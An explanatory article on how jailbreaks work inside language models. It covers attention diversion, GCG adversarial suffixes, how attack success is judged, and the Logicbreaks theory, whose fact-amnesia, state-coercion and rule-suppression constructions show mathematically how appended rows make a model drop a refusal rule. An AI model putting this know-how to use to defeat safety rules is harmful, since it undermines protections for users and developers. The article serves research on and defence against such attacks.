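# Attention diversion as a jailbreak mechanism: how a language model can lose hold of a safety rule

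## How a language model reads a rule, and what a jailbreak does to it

Attention diversion is a proposed explanation of how jailbreaks work. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train the model to decline such requests, and they also write rules into the text it receives with every message. Both safeguards rely on attention, the part of the model that carries information from one place in a text to another. If the explanation is right, a successful jailbreak leaves the rule and the request in the text but keeps attention from carrying enough information about one or the other to the point where the reply begins.

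Anyone who has a model's weights can measure its attention directly, so the idea is fairly easy to test. But researchers have used similar words for quite different events inside a model, and a measurement that supports one version of the idea may be irrelevant to another.

### From prompt to reply

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building a chatbot's reply one token at a time.

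The sequence contains more than the user's message. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a layout that starts with a system prompt, where the developer says what the assistant is and how it should behave. The user's message comes next, followed by template tokens, the formatting that marks the start of the reply and is the same in every conversation. Because these tokens come last, the model computes the first word of the reply at their position.

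The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in the standard architecture gives a rule in the system prompt more influence over the reply than the user's words have. Any priority the rule has comes from training.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A transformer gives each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a shared channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream, so it can use what earlier layers added.

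Each layer has attention heads, which run in parallel and add information from other tokens' vectors to the current one. In a chat model, they can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which works on one token's vector at a time. So if a developer writes "refer all medical questions to a pharmacist" at the top of the prompt, that sentence can affect a reply several hundred tokens later only through the attention heads.

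### A fixed budget of attention

Take one head, working at the last token before the reply. The head computes a query vector from that token and a key vector from each token it can draw on. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant that depends on the vectors' length, gives a raw match score, the attention logit. Call the logit of token *i* sᵢ. A function called softmax then turns the logits into attention weights:

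aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted sum,

o = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ

where cᵢ is the vector that the head copies from token *i*. (In the usual terminology, cᵢ is the token's value vector after it has passed through the head's output matrix.) The head adds *o* to the residual stream of the last token.

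Because the weights must sum to 1, a token can lose weight even when nothing about it changes. Suppose the head attends to five tokens. One carries the rule and has a logit of 2; the other four have a logit of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the rule's weight is 7.39 / 11.39, or 0.65. Appending one token with a logit of 3 adds exp(3), about 20.09, to the denominator. The rule's weight drops to 7.39 / 31.47, or 0.23, even though its wording, logit and copied vector are the same as before. The new token takes 0.64.

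In a real model, appended text may also change the rule's logit. Lower layers have already mixed some of the appended text into the last token's vector, which can alter the query. The vectors at the rule's own tokens stay the same, because those tokens come earlier and cannot draw on anything after them.

By the same arithmetic, appending twenty padding tokens, each with a logit of 0 in this head, would cut the rule's weight to 7.39 / 31.39, or 0.24, almost exactly as low as the single strong token did. A lower weight on the rule is therefore not enough by itself to identify an attack, and a study that reports one needs to compare the attack with harmless text of similar length.

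### Weight and contribution

Each token adds aᵢcᵢ, its weight times its copied vector, to the head's output. Suppose the copied vector has length 10 for the rule in the example and length 1 for the appended token. After the rule's weight has dropped to 0.23, it still contributes a vector of length 2.3, while the appended token contributes one of length 0.64. A token's weight alone therefore doesn't determine the size of its effect.

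Real models show the gap too. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a language model that predates today's chatbots. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on separator tokens, which only mark where a passage ends, and that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the copied vector and found that the separators contributed little. Separators with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. A head plausibly puts its weight on separators when it has nothing useful to fetch.

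For ordinary words they found almost no such relation (−0.06), and in an average head the vector lengths varied by about 22% around their mean. Raw weights are therefore still somewhat informative, but they are least reliable for formatting tokens and punctuation, which are common in chat prompts. BERT has no system prompt and no training in refusal, but a chat model computes the weighted sum in the same way.

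Contributions also have a direction, so even when a head gives the rule its full weight, another token can add a vector that offsets the rule's contribution. Rule suppression means that the model doesn't carry out a rule that applies. One cause is attention suppression, in which the rule's tokens receive less weight. Another is rule cancellation, in which the rule still contributes but an opposing contribution offsets it, so someone who looks only at weights will miss it.

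Information can also travel in stages. A head in an early layer may copy the gist of a rule to a token in the middle of the prompt, and a head in a later layer may copy it from there to the last token. The last token's attention weight on the rule's own words then understates how much information about the rule reaches that token.

### Written rules and trained refusal

The pharmacist instruction is a prompt-specified rule. It consists of tokens in the prompt, and deleting them removes the rule. A safety-trained chat model will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb even with an empty system prompt, because training has put the habit of refusing into its weights. This trained refusal has no rule tokens for a head to attend to.

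"Attention to the safety rule" therefore has a literal meaning only for written rules. For trained refusal, attention has to carry information about the harmful request. The model's layers must detect that the request is harmful and turn this into a refusal. The refusal shows up as activity along what researchers call the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations. The strength of this activity tracks whether the model will refuse.

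*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of rule-following by attention. It explicitly covers only rules given in the prompt, not whatever a language model learns in safety training. Its results may well extend to trained refusal, but that would need separate evidence. In practice the two safeguards often overlap. The paper opens with the example of a system prompt that tells the model to refuse questions about bombs, which a safety-trained model would refuse anyway. If a jailbreak got the model to answer, the reply alone could not show which safeguard had failed.

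### Adversarial suffixes and GCG

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that automates jailbreaking. Most jailbreaks at the time were scenarios that people wrote by hand, which took a lot of effort and gave uneven results. GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix, a string appended to the request that changes how the model responds. The string often looks like gibberish. Some suffixes work on many different requests, and some also worked on commercial chatbots that were not used in the search.

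GCG became the standard attack for research on jailbreak mechanisms, partly because its attacks all have the same structure, as Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. A researcher can run the same request with and without the suffix, and knows exactly which tokens are the attack. It is harder to separate the attack from the request when a role-play story wraps the request in three paragraphs of fiction. As a result, much of the evidence on attention concerns one family of attacks, and it is unclear how far it holds for jailbreaks that people write in plain language.

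### Three readings of "suppressing attention to the rule"

The literal reading is that the rule's text loses attention weight. Xue and colleagues test this by locating the tokens of a written rule and measuring how much attention weight they receive with and without the attack. The softmax example above illustrates this reading on a small scale. The reading applies only where there is a written rule to locate.

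Ben-Tov and colleagues study a setting with no written rule and measure how much the harmful request influences the last template token. They calculate contributions by multiplying each attention weight by the vector it copies and summing over heads, then compare the request's share with the suffix's. On this reading, the trained habit of refusing can be fully intact and still fail, because too little of the request reaches the token where it would trigger a refusal.

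Researchers can also start from the refusal and look for the heads that help produce it. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, score each head by how far its output pushes the model along the refusal direction, then look for heads whose score falls under attack. The score could fall because the head attends less to the request. It could equally fall because the head attends to attack tokens that push the model away from refusal, which would be closer to cancellation.

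Several of these things may happen in one jailbreak, but none implies the others. A model can break an instruction to answer only in French without any change in the heads that feed refusal, and those heads can become less active on a prompt that contains no rule. When two papers both report that an attack "suppresses attention", it helps to check which quantity fell in each, because they may differ.

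### How studies decide that an attack worked

This research usually measures a jailbreak's success by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. A person, a word list or another model judges each reply. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this judge is only a stand-in for the definition of harm that the researchers care about.

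In one set of tests, Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model output an exact target string. In the other, the model had to make a reasonable attempt at the harmful task, and deciding whether it had done so sometimes took human judgement. A criterion that was easier to apply soon spread. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a reply of pure nonsense counts as a success.

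Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice matters. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and judged the replies in three ways: with a phrase list, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with the model Qwen3-30B following the written scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. These are their success rates for GCG, with their results for Vicuna on the bare requests in the last row:

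| Target model | Phrase list | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, GCG | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, GCG | 74% | 24% | 28% |
| Vicuna-7B, no attack | 30% | 4% | 24% |

With 50 requests per cell, the smaller gaps could be noise, and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance, but the large gaps are hard to dismiss. The most extreme was for an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data, which scored 96.0% by phrase list and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. When they checked 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack, 31 had only translated the request back into English. No single judge is always stricter. The trained classifier scored an attack based on nested fiction at zero, while the Qwen3 judge scored it at 37%.

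The last row of the table matters because Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests without an attack, by the Qwen3 judge, so GCG's 34% is a gain of ten percentage points. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise interprets every success rate alongside the rate of unsafe replies without an attack.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If an attempt works with probability *p* and attempts are independent, at least one of *K* attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates two figures that papers tend to publish under one name: the average success rate over attempts and the share of requests where any attempt succeeded. The original GCG paper has this problem to a mild degree. It took deterministic outputs from the ChatGPT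 and Claude models, but checked eight candidate replies from Google's PaLM 2 and counted a success if any of them complied. Nguyen and colleagues put each request to Llama 2 a hundred times without a jailbreak. The measured success rate was 100% using the phrase list and 50% using the Qwen3 judge.

The attack success rate also depends on settings that aren't part of the attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which model size, the system prompt and the chat template all made a material difference.

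In research on mechanisms, the judge also decides which prompts count as successful attacks before anyone compares the model's attention in successes and failures. The three studies above sort prompts differently. In their main tests, Xue and colleagues require the output to match the specific wrong answer the attack aimed for. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a classifier that scores each reply from 0 to 1, and they count 0.65 and above as success, 0.35 and below as failure, and anything in between as borderline. Yin and colleagues keep only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3 out of roughly 10,000 attack samples. Success rates therefore cannot sensibly be compared across these studies. Comparisons within a study are much more reliable when they use the same judge and the same requests before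 and after a change to the model's attention.

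## A mathematical model of rule-following by attention

The claim that a jailbreak takes attention away from a written rule depends on an account of how attention applies rules. Xue and colleagues offer one that is simple enough to prove theorems about. They take a transformer with one layer and one attention head, choose its weights by hand so that it applies if-then rules correctly, and work out which additions to the input make it fail. The attack they construct against a rule doesn't depend on taking attention away from it. They prove attention suppression in a separate theorem, which is weaker than its name suggests.

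### Rules that can only add conclusions

The theory covers rules of the form "if P and Q, then R", where each letter stands for a proposition (a statement that is either true or false). Logicians call this system propositional Horn logic. A rule can have any number of premises, and applying it can add conclusions but never withdraw them.

The paper's running example comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players turn items into other items. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. Write A for having a sheep, B for wool, C for string, D for a log, E for a stick and F for a fishing rod. The recipes are then:

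- A → B
- B → C
- D → E
- C and E → F

The player starts with a sheep and a log, so the known facts are A and D. To find everything the player can make, a standard procedure called forward chaining compares every rule with the facts known so far, adds the conclusions of all the rules whose premises hold, and repeats until nothing new turns up:

{A, D} → {A, B, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

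The fishing rod takes three steps because it needs string, which needs wool. Now suppose the procedure skips the rule D → E:

{A, D} → {A, B, D} → {A, B, C, D}

The process stops here, and E never appears. Losing one rule also blocks everything that depends on it, so F never appears either, even though the recipe for F is still in the list.

Each set in these chains is a state. With six propositions, a state is a string of six zeros and ones, so {A, D} is 100100. A rule is a pair of such strings, α for the premises and β for the conclusion, which makes "C and E → F" the pair (001010, 000001). One step of forward chaining takes a state x to

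Apply(x) = x OR (every β whose α is contained in x)

where OR works position by position.

Refusal fits the same form. On the blog DebugML, where they explain the work in plainer terms, Xue and colleagues give the example of a safety prompt that tells the model to reject a query if the user is not an admin and asks about bomb-building. The refusal is a conclusion, like the fishing rod, and the model complies when that conclusion fails to appear. Splitting the rule in two makes the later attacks easier to follow. Let N stand for "the user is not an admin", Q for "the user asks how to build a bomb", H for "the request is hazardous" and R for "refuse". The rules are Q → H and "N and H → R", and the correct chain is

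{N, Q} → {N, Q, H} → {N, Q, H, R}

N has to be a proposition in its own right because these rules have no way to say "not".

### What counts as following the rules

Xue and colleagues define correct rule-following by three properties of the chain of states:

- **Monotone:** each state contains everything in the state before it.
- **Maximal:** if a rule's premises hold in one state, its conclusion is in the next.
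- **Sound:** a proposition appears in a state only if it was in the previous one or is the conclusion of a rule that applied there.

By their Theorem 2.3, a chain that starts from the known facts is monotone, maximal and sound exactly when forward chaining produces it. Monotonicity means that the state after x contains all of x, and maximality means that it contains every conclusion that follows from x, so it contains all of Apply(x). Soundness means that it contains nothing else, so it equals Apply(x). Conversely, a chain produced by forward chaining has all three properties by the definition of Apply.

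Any departure from correct inference therefore breaks at least one of the three properties, so Xue and colleagues can cover every kind of failure by looking for one attack per property.

Maximality is stricter than common sense requires. A reasoner that applied one recipe at a time would still get to the fishing rod, but would violate maximality at the first step. Xue and colleagues accept this strictness so that they don't have to decide the order in which rules apply.

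### One step of inference in one attention head

Each rule is one row of the transformer's input, equivalent to a token's vector in a language model. For *n* propositions, a row has 2*n* numbers, with the premises in the first half and the conclusion in the second. The last row holds the current state, written as a rule with no premises, and the attention head computes its output at that row.

The head compares the state with the premises of every row. Its weights make the attention logit

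−λ × (number of the row's premises that the state lacks)

where λ is a large positive constant. A rule that applies scores 0, and any other rule scores −λ or lower. After softmax, the rows that apply share nearly all the attention equally. With λ = 10, the first step of the recipe example looks like this:

| Row | Missing premises | Logit | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | none | 0 | 0.333 |
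| B → C | B | −10 | 0.000015 |
| D → E | none | 0 | 0.333 |
| C and E → F | C, E | −20 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| State {A, D} | none | 0 | 0.333 |

The head copies the conclusion half of each row, multiplies it by the row's weight and adds up the results. B and E each receive 0.333, while C receives almost nothing. The layer adds this output to the current state, and the feed-forward block then pushes every entry to 0 or 1. This gives the correct new state, {A, B, D, E}, which becomes a new last row, and the transformer runs again.

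The head uses a sum in place of OR. This works as long as all the numbers are zero or positive, because the feed-forward block turns any clearly positive total into a 1, however many rules contributed to it. But a sum can also contain negative terms, which have no equivalent in OR, and the attacks exploit this difference.

Theorem 3.1 states that a transformer of this kind exists for any number *n* of propositions, with rows of width 2*n* and a feed-forward block four times as wide. It produces the correct chain for every set of rules and facts, as long as the number of rules plus the number of steps isn't too large.

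The proviso is needed because the attention weights always sum to 1. By the third step of the example, the input has seven rows (four rules and three states), and all seven apply, so F receives only 1/7. With a thousand applicable rows it would receive 0.001, and the feed-forward block would still have to map that to a yes. The many small weights on rules that don't apply must also not add up to a yes. With λ = 10, about 22,000 rules that share a conclusion and each lack one premise would contribute as much to that conclusion as one rule that applies. Larger numbers in the weight matrices let the model handle more rows, but there is a limit for any fixed choice of weights.

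### Fact amnesia and state coercion

An attack in this setting is a suffix of a few rows appended to the prompt. The last row restates the known facts, so the head starts from the same state as before. A suffix that changed the starting facts would not count as an attack. Theorem 3.3 gives a two-row suffix against each of the three properties, under mild conditions.

Fact amnesia breaks monotonicity by making a known fact disappear. The attacker adds a row with no premises and a large negative number in the position of the fact. The row has nothing to satisfy, so it applies in every state, and its negative number outweighs whatever supports the fact. In the refusal example, an attacker could target N:

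{N, Q} → {Q, H}

The model has derived that the request is hazardous (H), but it no longer has the fact that the user is not an admin (N). The rule "N and H → R" therefore doesn't apply, so the model never produces the refusal (R).

The attack changes the result only if it removes a fact before the step that uses it. If it removes the sheep (A) in the recipe example, the player still ends up with a fishing rod, because the first step has already used A to derive B and no later rule uses A.

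State coercion breaks soundness. The appended row again has no premises, and it contains a large positive number for every proposition the attacker wants and a large negative number for all the others. These numbers outweigh the rest of the sum, so the next state is whatever the attacker chose. In one of the paper's examples, the state goes directly from {A, D} to {F}, which means it contains a fishing rod even though there was no string or stick to make it from, and it no longer contains the sheep.

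### Suppressing a rule by cancelling it

Rule suppression breaks maximality. To suppress a rule (α, β), Xue and colleagues append the row (α, −β), which has the same premises and the opposite conclusion. For example, they suppress D → E by appending D → −E.

Because the two rows have identical premises, the head gives them identical logits and therefore identical weights. One adds E and the other subtracts the same amount. It is instructive to compare this with a harmless suffix of the same length, made of two more copies of the state row. In the first step, leaving out weights too small to matter:

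| | No suffix | Harmless suffix | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on A → B | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Weight on D → E | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Weight on D → −E | – | – | 1/5 |
| Head's output for B | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Head's output for E | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0 |

The attack succeeds because E's total is zero, which is rule cancellation. The weight on D → E also falls under attack, from 1/3 to 1/5, but it falls just as far with the harmless suffix, which leaves the rule working. The weight on A → B falls by the same amount too, and B still appears. Measuring attention on the rule's own row therefore could not distinguish the attack from the harmless suffix.

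The extra row stays in the input, so it cancels the rule at every later step. The chain runs {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, B, C, D} and then stops, just as it would if D → E were not in the list.

The attack works only if the conclusion isn't already known. The layer adds its output to the current state, so a fact already there would remain if the layer contributed zero. The rules must also be distinct. If the developer writes D → E twice, E receives 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6 and still appears, although the attacker could respond by doubling the negative entry. No rule in Horn logic corresponds to the row D → −E, since rules can only add facts. The nearest English equivalent might be "if you have a log, you can't make a stick", but the theory doesn't show that a language model turns such a sentence into a negative copy of the rule.

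### Why a single head cannot pick out one rule to ignore

In a 2024 draft of the paper, Xue and colleagues presented a different suffix for rule suppression, one that did rely on diverting attention. Its extra row had no conclusion, and its premise half had a large negative number, −κ, at every position that wasn't a premise of the target rule. The head subtracts λ times the entry for each proposition missing from the state, so a negative entry for a missing proposition raises the row's score. In the state {A, D}, with D → E as the target, B, C, E and F each add λκ, and the row scores 4λκ. Every rule that applies scores 0, so the extra row receives nearly all the attention.

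That suppresses D → E, but it also suppresses A → B, so the chain stops at {A, D}. The suffix breaks maximality, as the theorem requires, but it doesn't target a specific rule. The published paper uses the cancelling row instead.

The trouble is general to a single head. The ratio between two attention weights depends only on the difference between their logits:

aᵢ / aⱼ = exp(logit of *i* − logit of *j*)

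If the suffix ends by restating the same state, the query and the logits of the original rows don't change, so every original rule loses the same fraction of its weight, whatever else the attacker appends. On DebugML, Xue and colleagues describe the aim as drawing attention away from the target rule without affecting the others. In this model, no appended row can do that through the weights alone, and the cancelling row is selective because of what it contributes.

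This restriction doesn't apply to larger models with several layers, where a suffix can change the query that a later head computes. That change may lower one rule's logit and not another's. Selective loss of attention is therefore possible in a chat model, but the one-layer construction doesn't explain how it would happen.

### Theorem 3.4: a row that outscores the rule

The hand-built head compares the state with each row's premises in a very simple way, but a trained head can use any numbers for the comparison. Xue and colleagues examine what an attacker could do against such a head in Theorem 3.4, "Attention Suppression". The theorem concerns a row that still carries the opposite conclusion −β but whose premise half the attacker can choose freely.

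The last row holds a state x and no premises. In general, then, the logit of a rule (α, β) is

x · Mα + x · Kβ

where the matrix M governs how the state matches premises and the matrix K how it matches conclusions. (The dot is the dot product.) The attacker wants a row (α′, −β) with a higher logit than the rule's in every state that contains at least one true proposition. In the empty state both logits are zero, so the theorem leaves it out.

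Start with the gap between the two logits. Reversing the conclusion flips the sign of its term, which gives

gap = x · [M(α′ − α) − 2Kβ]

The state appears only outside the bracket. If the attacker can make every entry of the bracket equal to some positive number *c*, the gap becomes *c* times the number of true propositions in x, which is positive in every non-empty state. So the attacker needs

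M(α′ − α) = 2Kβ + *c***1**

where **1** is the vector of all ones. If M is invertible, this has the solution

α′ = α + M⁻¹(2Kβ + *c***1**)

The right side doesn't depend on x, so a single row beats the rule in every state, and the attacker doesn't need to know which facts will be true when the rule comes up. If M isn't invertible, the equation may have no solution. There may also be a state for which x · Mα′ is zero for every α′, so changing the premise half has no effect in that state.

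Here is a small case with two propositions, P and R, and the rule P → R. Let M have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), let K be zero and set *c* = 1. The rule's premise half is (1, 0), and the formula gives α′ = (4/3, 1/3). The last column shows how much attention the rule would keep if the head had only these two rows to choose from:

| State | Rule's logit | Added row's logit | Rule's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
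| {P} | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |
| {R} | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| {P, R} | 3 | 5 | 0.12 |

The version here differs from the paper's published statement in two ways. The published statement requires the block M_ab of the attention matrix to be invertible, while M here refers to the block M_ba, because the state supplies the query in the paper's definition of attention. The published statement also omits a bias term that the definition adds to the query.

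The bias changes a row's logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the state. In the hand-built head, it penalises missing premises. If *k* of the *n* propositions are true, the bias changes the gap from *ck* to *c*(*k* − *n*), which is never positive when *c* is positive. A negative *c* makes the gap positive in every state except the one where all propositions are true, and there the reasoner has nothing left to derive. A row with negative *c* attracts attention in the same way as the diverting row from the 2024 draft. For a trained head with an arbitrary bias, an invertible M alone does not guarantee that one row works in every state.

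### What the theorem gives an attacker

The rule can keep much of the attention even when another row has a higher logit. In the small case above, the rule keeps 27% of the attention in two of the three states. If the added row's logit were only 0.1 higher than the rule's, the rule would keep 47%. A single competing row must lead by about 2.9 to push the rule's share below 5%.

The row in the theorem doesn't need to reduce the rule's weight that far, because it also contains −β. If the head copies conclusions as faithfully as the hand-built one does, then once the row has more weight than the rule, it subtracts more from the conclusion than the rule adds, and the total is negative. The theorem combines attention suppression with cancellation. It shows that the rule can lose attention, but this loss need not be what stops the rule.

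In theory, an attacker could do without the opposite conclusion, because increasing *c* widens the gap without limit and the rule's weight goes to zero. But α′ grows along with *c*, and its entries are arbitrary real numbers. Someone attacking a chatbot can only type tokens, each of which has a fixed vector. There may be no token whose vector is close to (4/3, 1/3), let alone to a much larger version of it. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they assume suitable tokens exist. They argue that this is possible because a model probably doesn't use all of its embedding space for reasoning.

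The theory also omits layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector and so shrinks very large ones. Repeating a row can partly make up for this shrinking. If each of 20 copies gets the same attention as the rule, the rule is left with 1/21 of the total, or about 5%. The small trained models in the next section include layer normalisation, and suffixes found by search still lower the attention on the targeted rule.

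Xue and colleagues call the assumption of an invertible block mild because trained attention matrices are often only approximately low-rank. But a nearly non-invertible matrix has an inverse with very large entries, so the row that the formula produces may be enormous and of little use to an attacker. In an ordinary transformer with many heads, the assumption usually fails. Each head in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues compares tokens through 64 dimensions, while the vectors have 512. If those vectors were split into premise and conclusion halves, each block would be 256 by 256 with a rank of at most 64, so it would have no inverse. A row that outscores the rule may still exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

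A defender can compete with an attack for the model's attention by adding to a rule's logit. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this method using the Logicbreaks framework.

### Limits of the model

Xue and colleagues describe the connection between their theory and large language models as only correlational and warn against drawing definitive conclusions about large models from it. Theorem 3.1 is about what a one-layer transformer can represent, and they acknowledge on DebugML that they cannot guarantee that training leads a model to the correct weights. A chat model has dozens of layers with many attention heads in each, and it may follow rules in a quite different way.

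The logic is also limited because propositional rules can't express "for all" or "there exists". An instruction to refuse any request that would help someone build a weapon therefore has to become a separate rule for each kind of request. Adding quantifiers isn't simple, because applying every rule at once could then produce infinitely many new facts.

The rows have no positions, so the head treats a rule from the system prompt the same way as a row appended by the user. The mathematical model therefore leaves out whatever a chat model has learned in training about whose instructions take priority.

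Finally, the theory does not cover trained refusal, which has no row for an attacker to outscore or to copy with the sign reversed. Something like fact amnesia could still occur if an attack kept the model from detecting that the request is harmful, but none of the theorems addresses that case.

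## Experiments on small models trained to follow rules

The theorems are about a transformer whose weights Xue and colleagues chose by hand. A model that learns to follow rules from examples might follow them differently and fail in different places, so they also trained two kinds of model and attacked them. The smaller kind has one layer and one attention head, like the hand-built reasoner, and works on the same rows of numbers. The larger kind is GPT-2, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which they trained further to answer questions about Minecraft recipes in English. None of these models has had safety training, so the results apply only to rules stated in the prompt.

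### Training a one-layer reasoner

Each training problem starts from a single known fact, A, and contains 32 rules. Six of them matter:

- A → B, A → C and A → D
- B and C → E
- C and D → F
- E and F → G

The other 26 rules are random, except that each of them has the premise H. Since H never becomes true, none of them ever applies. The correct chain is

{A} → {A, B, C, D} → {A, B, C, D, E, F} → {A, B, C, D, E, F, G}

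and a predicted state counts as correct only if the model gets every one of the *n* propositions right.

Models with rows of width 2*n* or more did this with high accuracy through all three steps, while narrower ones became less accurate. Theorem 3.1 also uses a width of 2*n*, so training can produce a working reasoner at about the size the theory requires.

It may not be the same reasoner, though. Every problem has the same structure, with different propositions in the roles, and H is a premise of 26 of the 32 rules. A model could learn to ignore any rule that contains the most common premise, without checking whether that premise holds. This shortcut would work on these problems but fail on most other sets of rules.

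### Why the constructed attacks need repeating

The suffixes from the theory failed against the trained reasoners when used unchanged. Fact amnesia and rule suppression worked once Xue and colleagues repeated the attacking row several times. They attributed the initial failure to layer normalisation, which GPT-2's design applies to each row before the attention head processes it.

Layer normalisation subtracts a row's mean from each of its entries, divides by the row's standard deviation and then applies a learned scaling. Take a fact-amnesia row for two propositions, (0, 0, −κ, 0), where κ is the large number that is supposed to overwhelm the fact. The mean is −κ/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433κ, so before the learned scaling the row becomes

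(0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58)

whether κ is 10 or 10,000. An attacker can no longer win with one enormous number, but can still add more rows.

This explains fact amnesia well. It is less convincing for rule suppression, because the cancelling row (α, −β) contains only the entries 0, 1 and −1, and there is nothing large in it to shrink. A likelier reason is that a single copy cancels the rule with no margin. Suppose *m* rows apply at some step, the attacker appends *k* cancelling copies, and the head splits its attention evenly. The total for the targeted conclusion is then

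(1 − *k*) / (*m* + *k*)

With one copy, the total is exactly zero. If a trained head gives the copy slightly less weight than the rule, the total stays positive and the model might still reach the conclusion. With *m* = 7, five copies lower the total to −0.33, so it would stay negative despite small errors in the weights.

The same arithmetic suggests that too many copies could backfire. Every other conclusion that a single rule supports gets 1/(*m* + *k*), which falls from 0.13 with one copy to 0.04 with twenty, so the model may start to lose those conclusions too. In the experiments, success didn't rise steadily with the number of copies. Xue and colleagues attribute this to their strict standard, which requires all three states to match the intended wrong answer. When they counted any departure from the correct answer, success mostly rose with repetition.

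State coercion failed no matter how many copies of the row the suffix contained. Adding copies did make the model's outputs for different prompts increasingly similar, an effect DebugML describes as "converging". So the suffix was overriding the prompt without producing the state the attacker had chosen.

### Attacks found by optimisation

Xue and colleagues then used an optimiser to choose the suffix. The suffix had two rows, which could contain any real numbers, and the optimiser adjusted them to bring the model's states as close as possible to a chosen wrong sequence. Fact amnesia succeeded in at least 99% of cases at every model size, rule suppression in 100%, and state coercion in 57% to 77%. Two rows can therefore be enough for all three attacks, even with layer normalisation, but the theory doesn't provide the rows that work.

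For rule suppression, they report how much attention the targeted rule received. The last column below is a calculation of what its weight would be if the attacker added two rows that match exactly as well as the rule does:

| Number of propositions | No attack | Attack | Two equally matching rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 48 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 32 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
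| 16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The first entry is 0.29 divided by 1 + 2 × 0.29. In the hand-built head, restating the known facts twice would dilute attention to an applicable rule in this way, but the head would still apply the rule. The trained heads may treat restated facts differently, and the formula is only rough when applied to averages. Still, a harmless suffix could plausibly cause most of the reported fall, and the paper gives no figures for one.

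The remaining weight isn't negligible either. In the fishing-rod example, the hand-built reasoner still applies a rule that has only a seventh (0.14) of the attention. How little a trained reasoner needs is unknown. But if a rule fails every time while keeping around half of its usual weight, something besides the lost attention is probably blocking it, and an opposing contribution is the obvious candidate. Checking this would require measuring what the optimised rows add to the rule's conclusion, but Xue and colleagues report only the attention.

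Their evidence on fact amnesia is harder to interpret. In the optimised suffixes, the entries for the fact to be forgotten average between 0.01 and 0.04, and the others between 0.08 and 0.13. If these are ordinary averages, as the appendix suggests, the targeted entries are lower than the rest, which is the direction the theory predicts, but they aren't negative. According to the caption, the targeted entries have the *larger* average magnitude, which is inconsistent with these figures.

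For state coercion, the theory predicts a suffix with large entries throughout. With 64 propositions, the suffix entries have an average magnitude of 3.89, compared with 0.05 for the original prompt. This resembles the theoretical attack, but the large entries may contribute little to the attack's success because layer normalisation removes a row's overall size before the head processes it.

### Minecraft recipes in GPT-2

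In the GPT-2 experiments, the rules are English sentences such as "If I have Sheep, then I can create Wool". The prompt lists several rules and then some starting items. The model has to write one sentence for each item it can make ("I have Sheep, and so I can create Wool") and finish by stating that it cannot create anything else.

Xue and colleagues took recipes from a public collection and treated them as a network in which each item depends on its ingredients. They drew small connected groups of recipes, put several groups in each prompt and chose the starting items at random, so some items in a prompt may be impossible to make. They built three datasets, with recipe chains of at most one, three or five steps, and trained a separate GPT-2 on 65,536 prompts from each. All three models reached at least 85% accuracy on prompts they hadn't seen.

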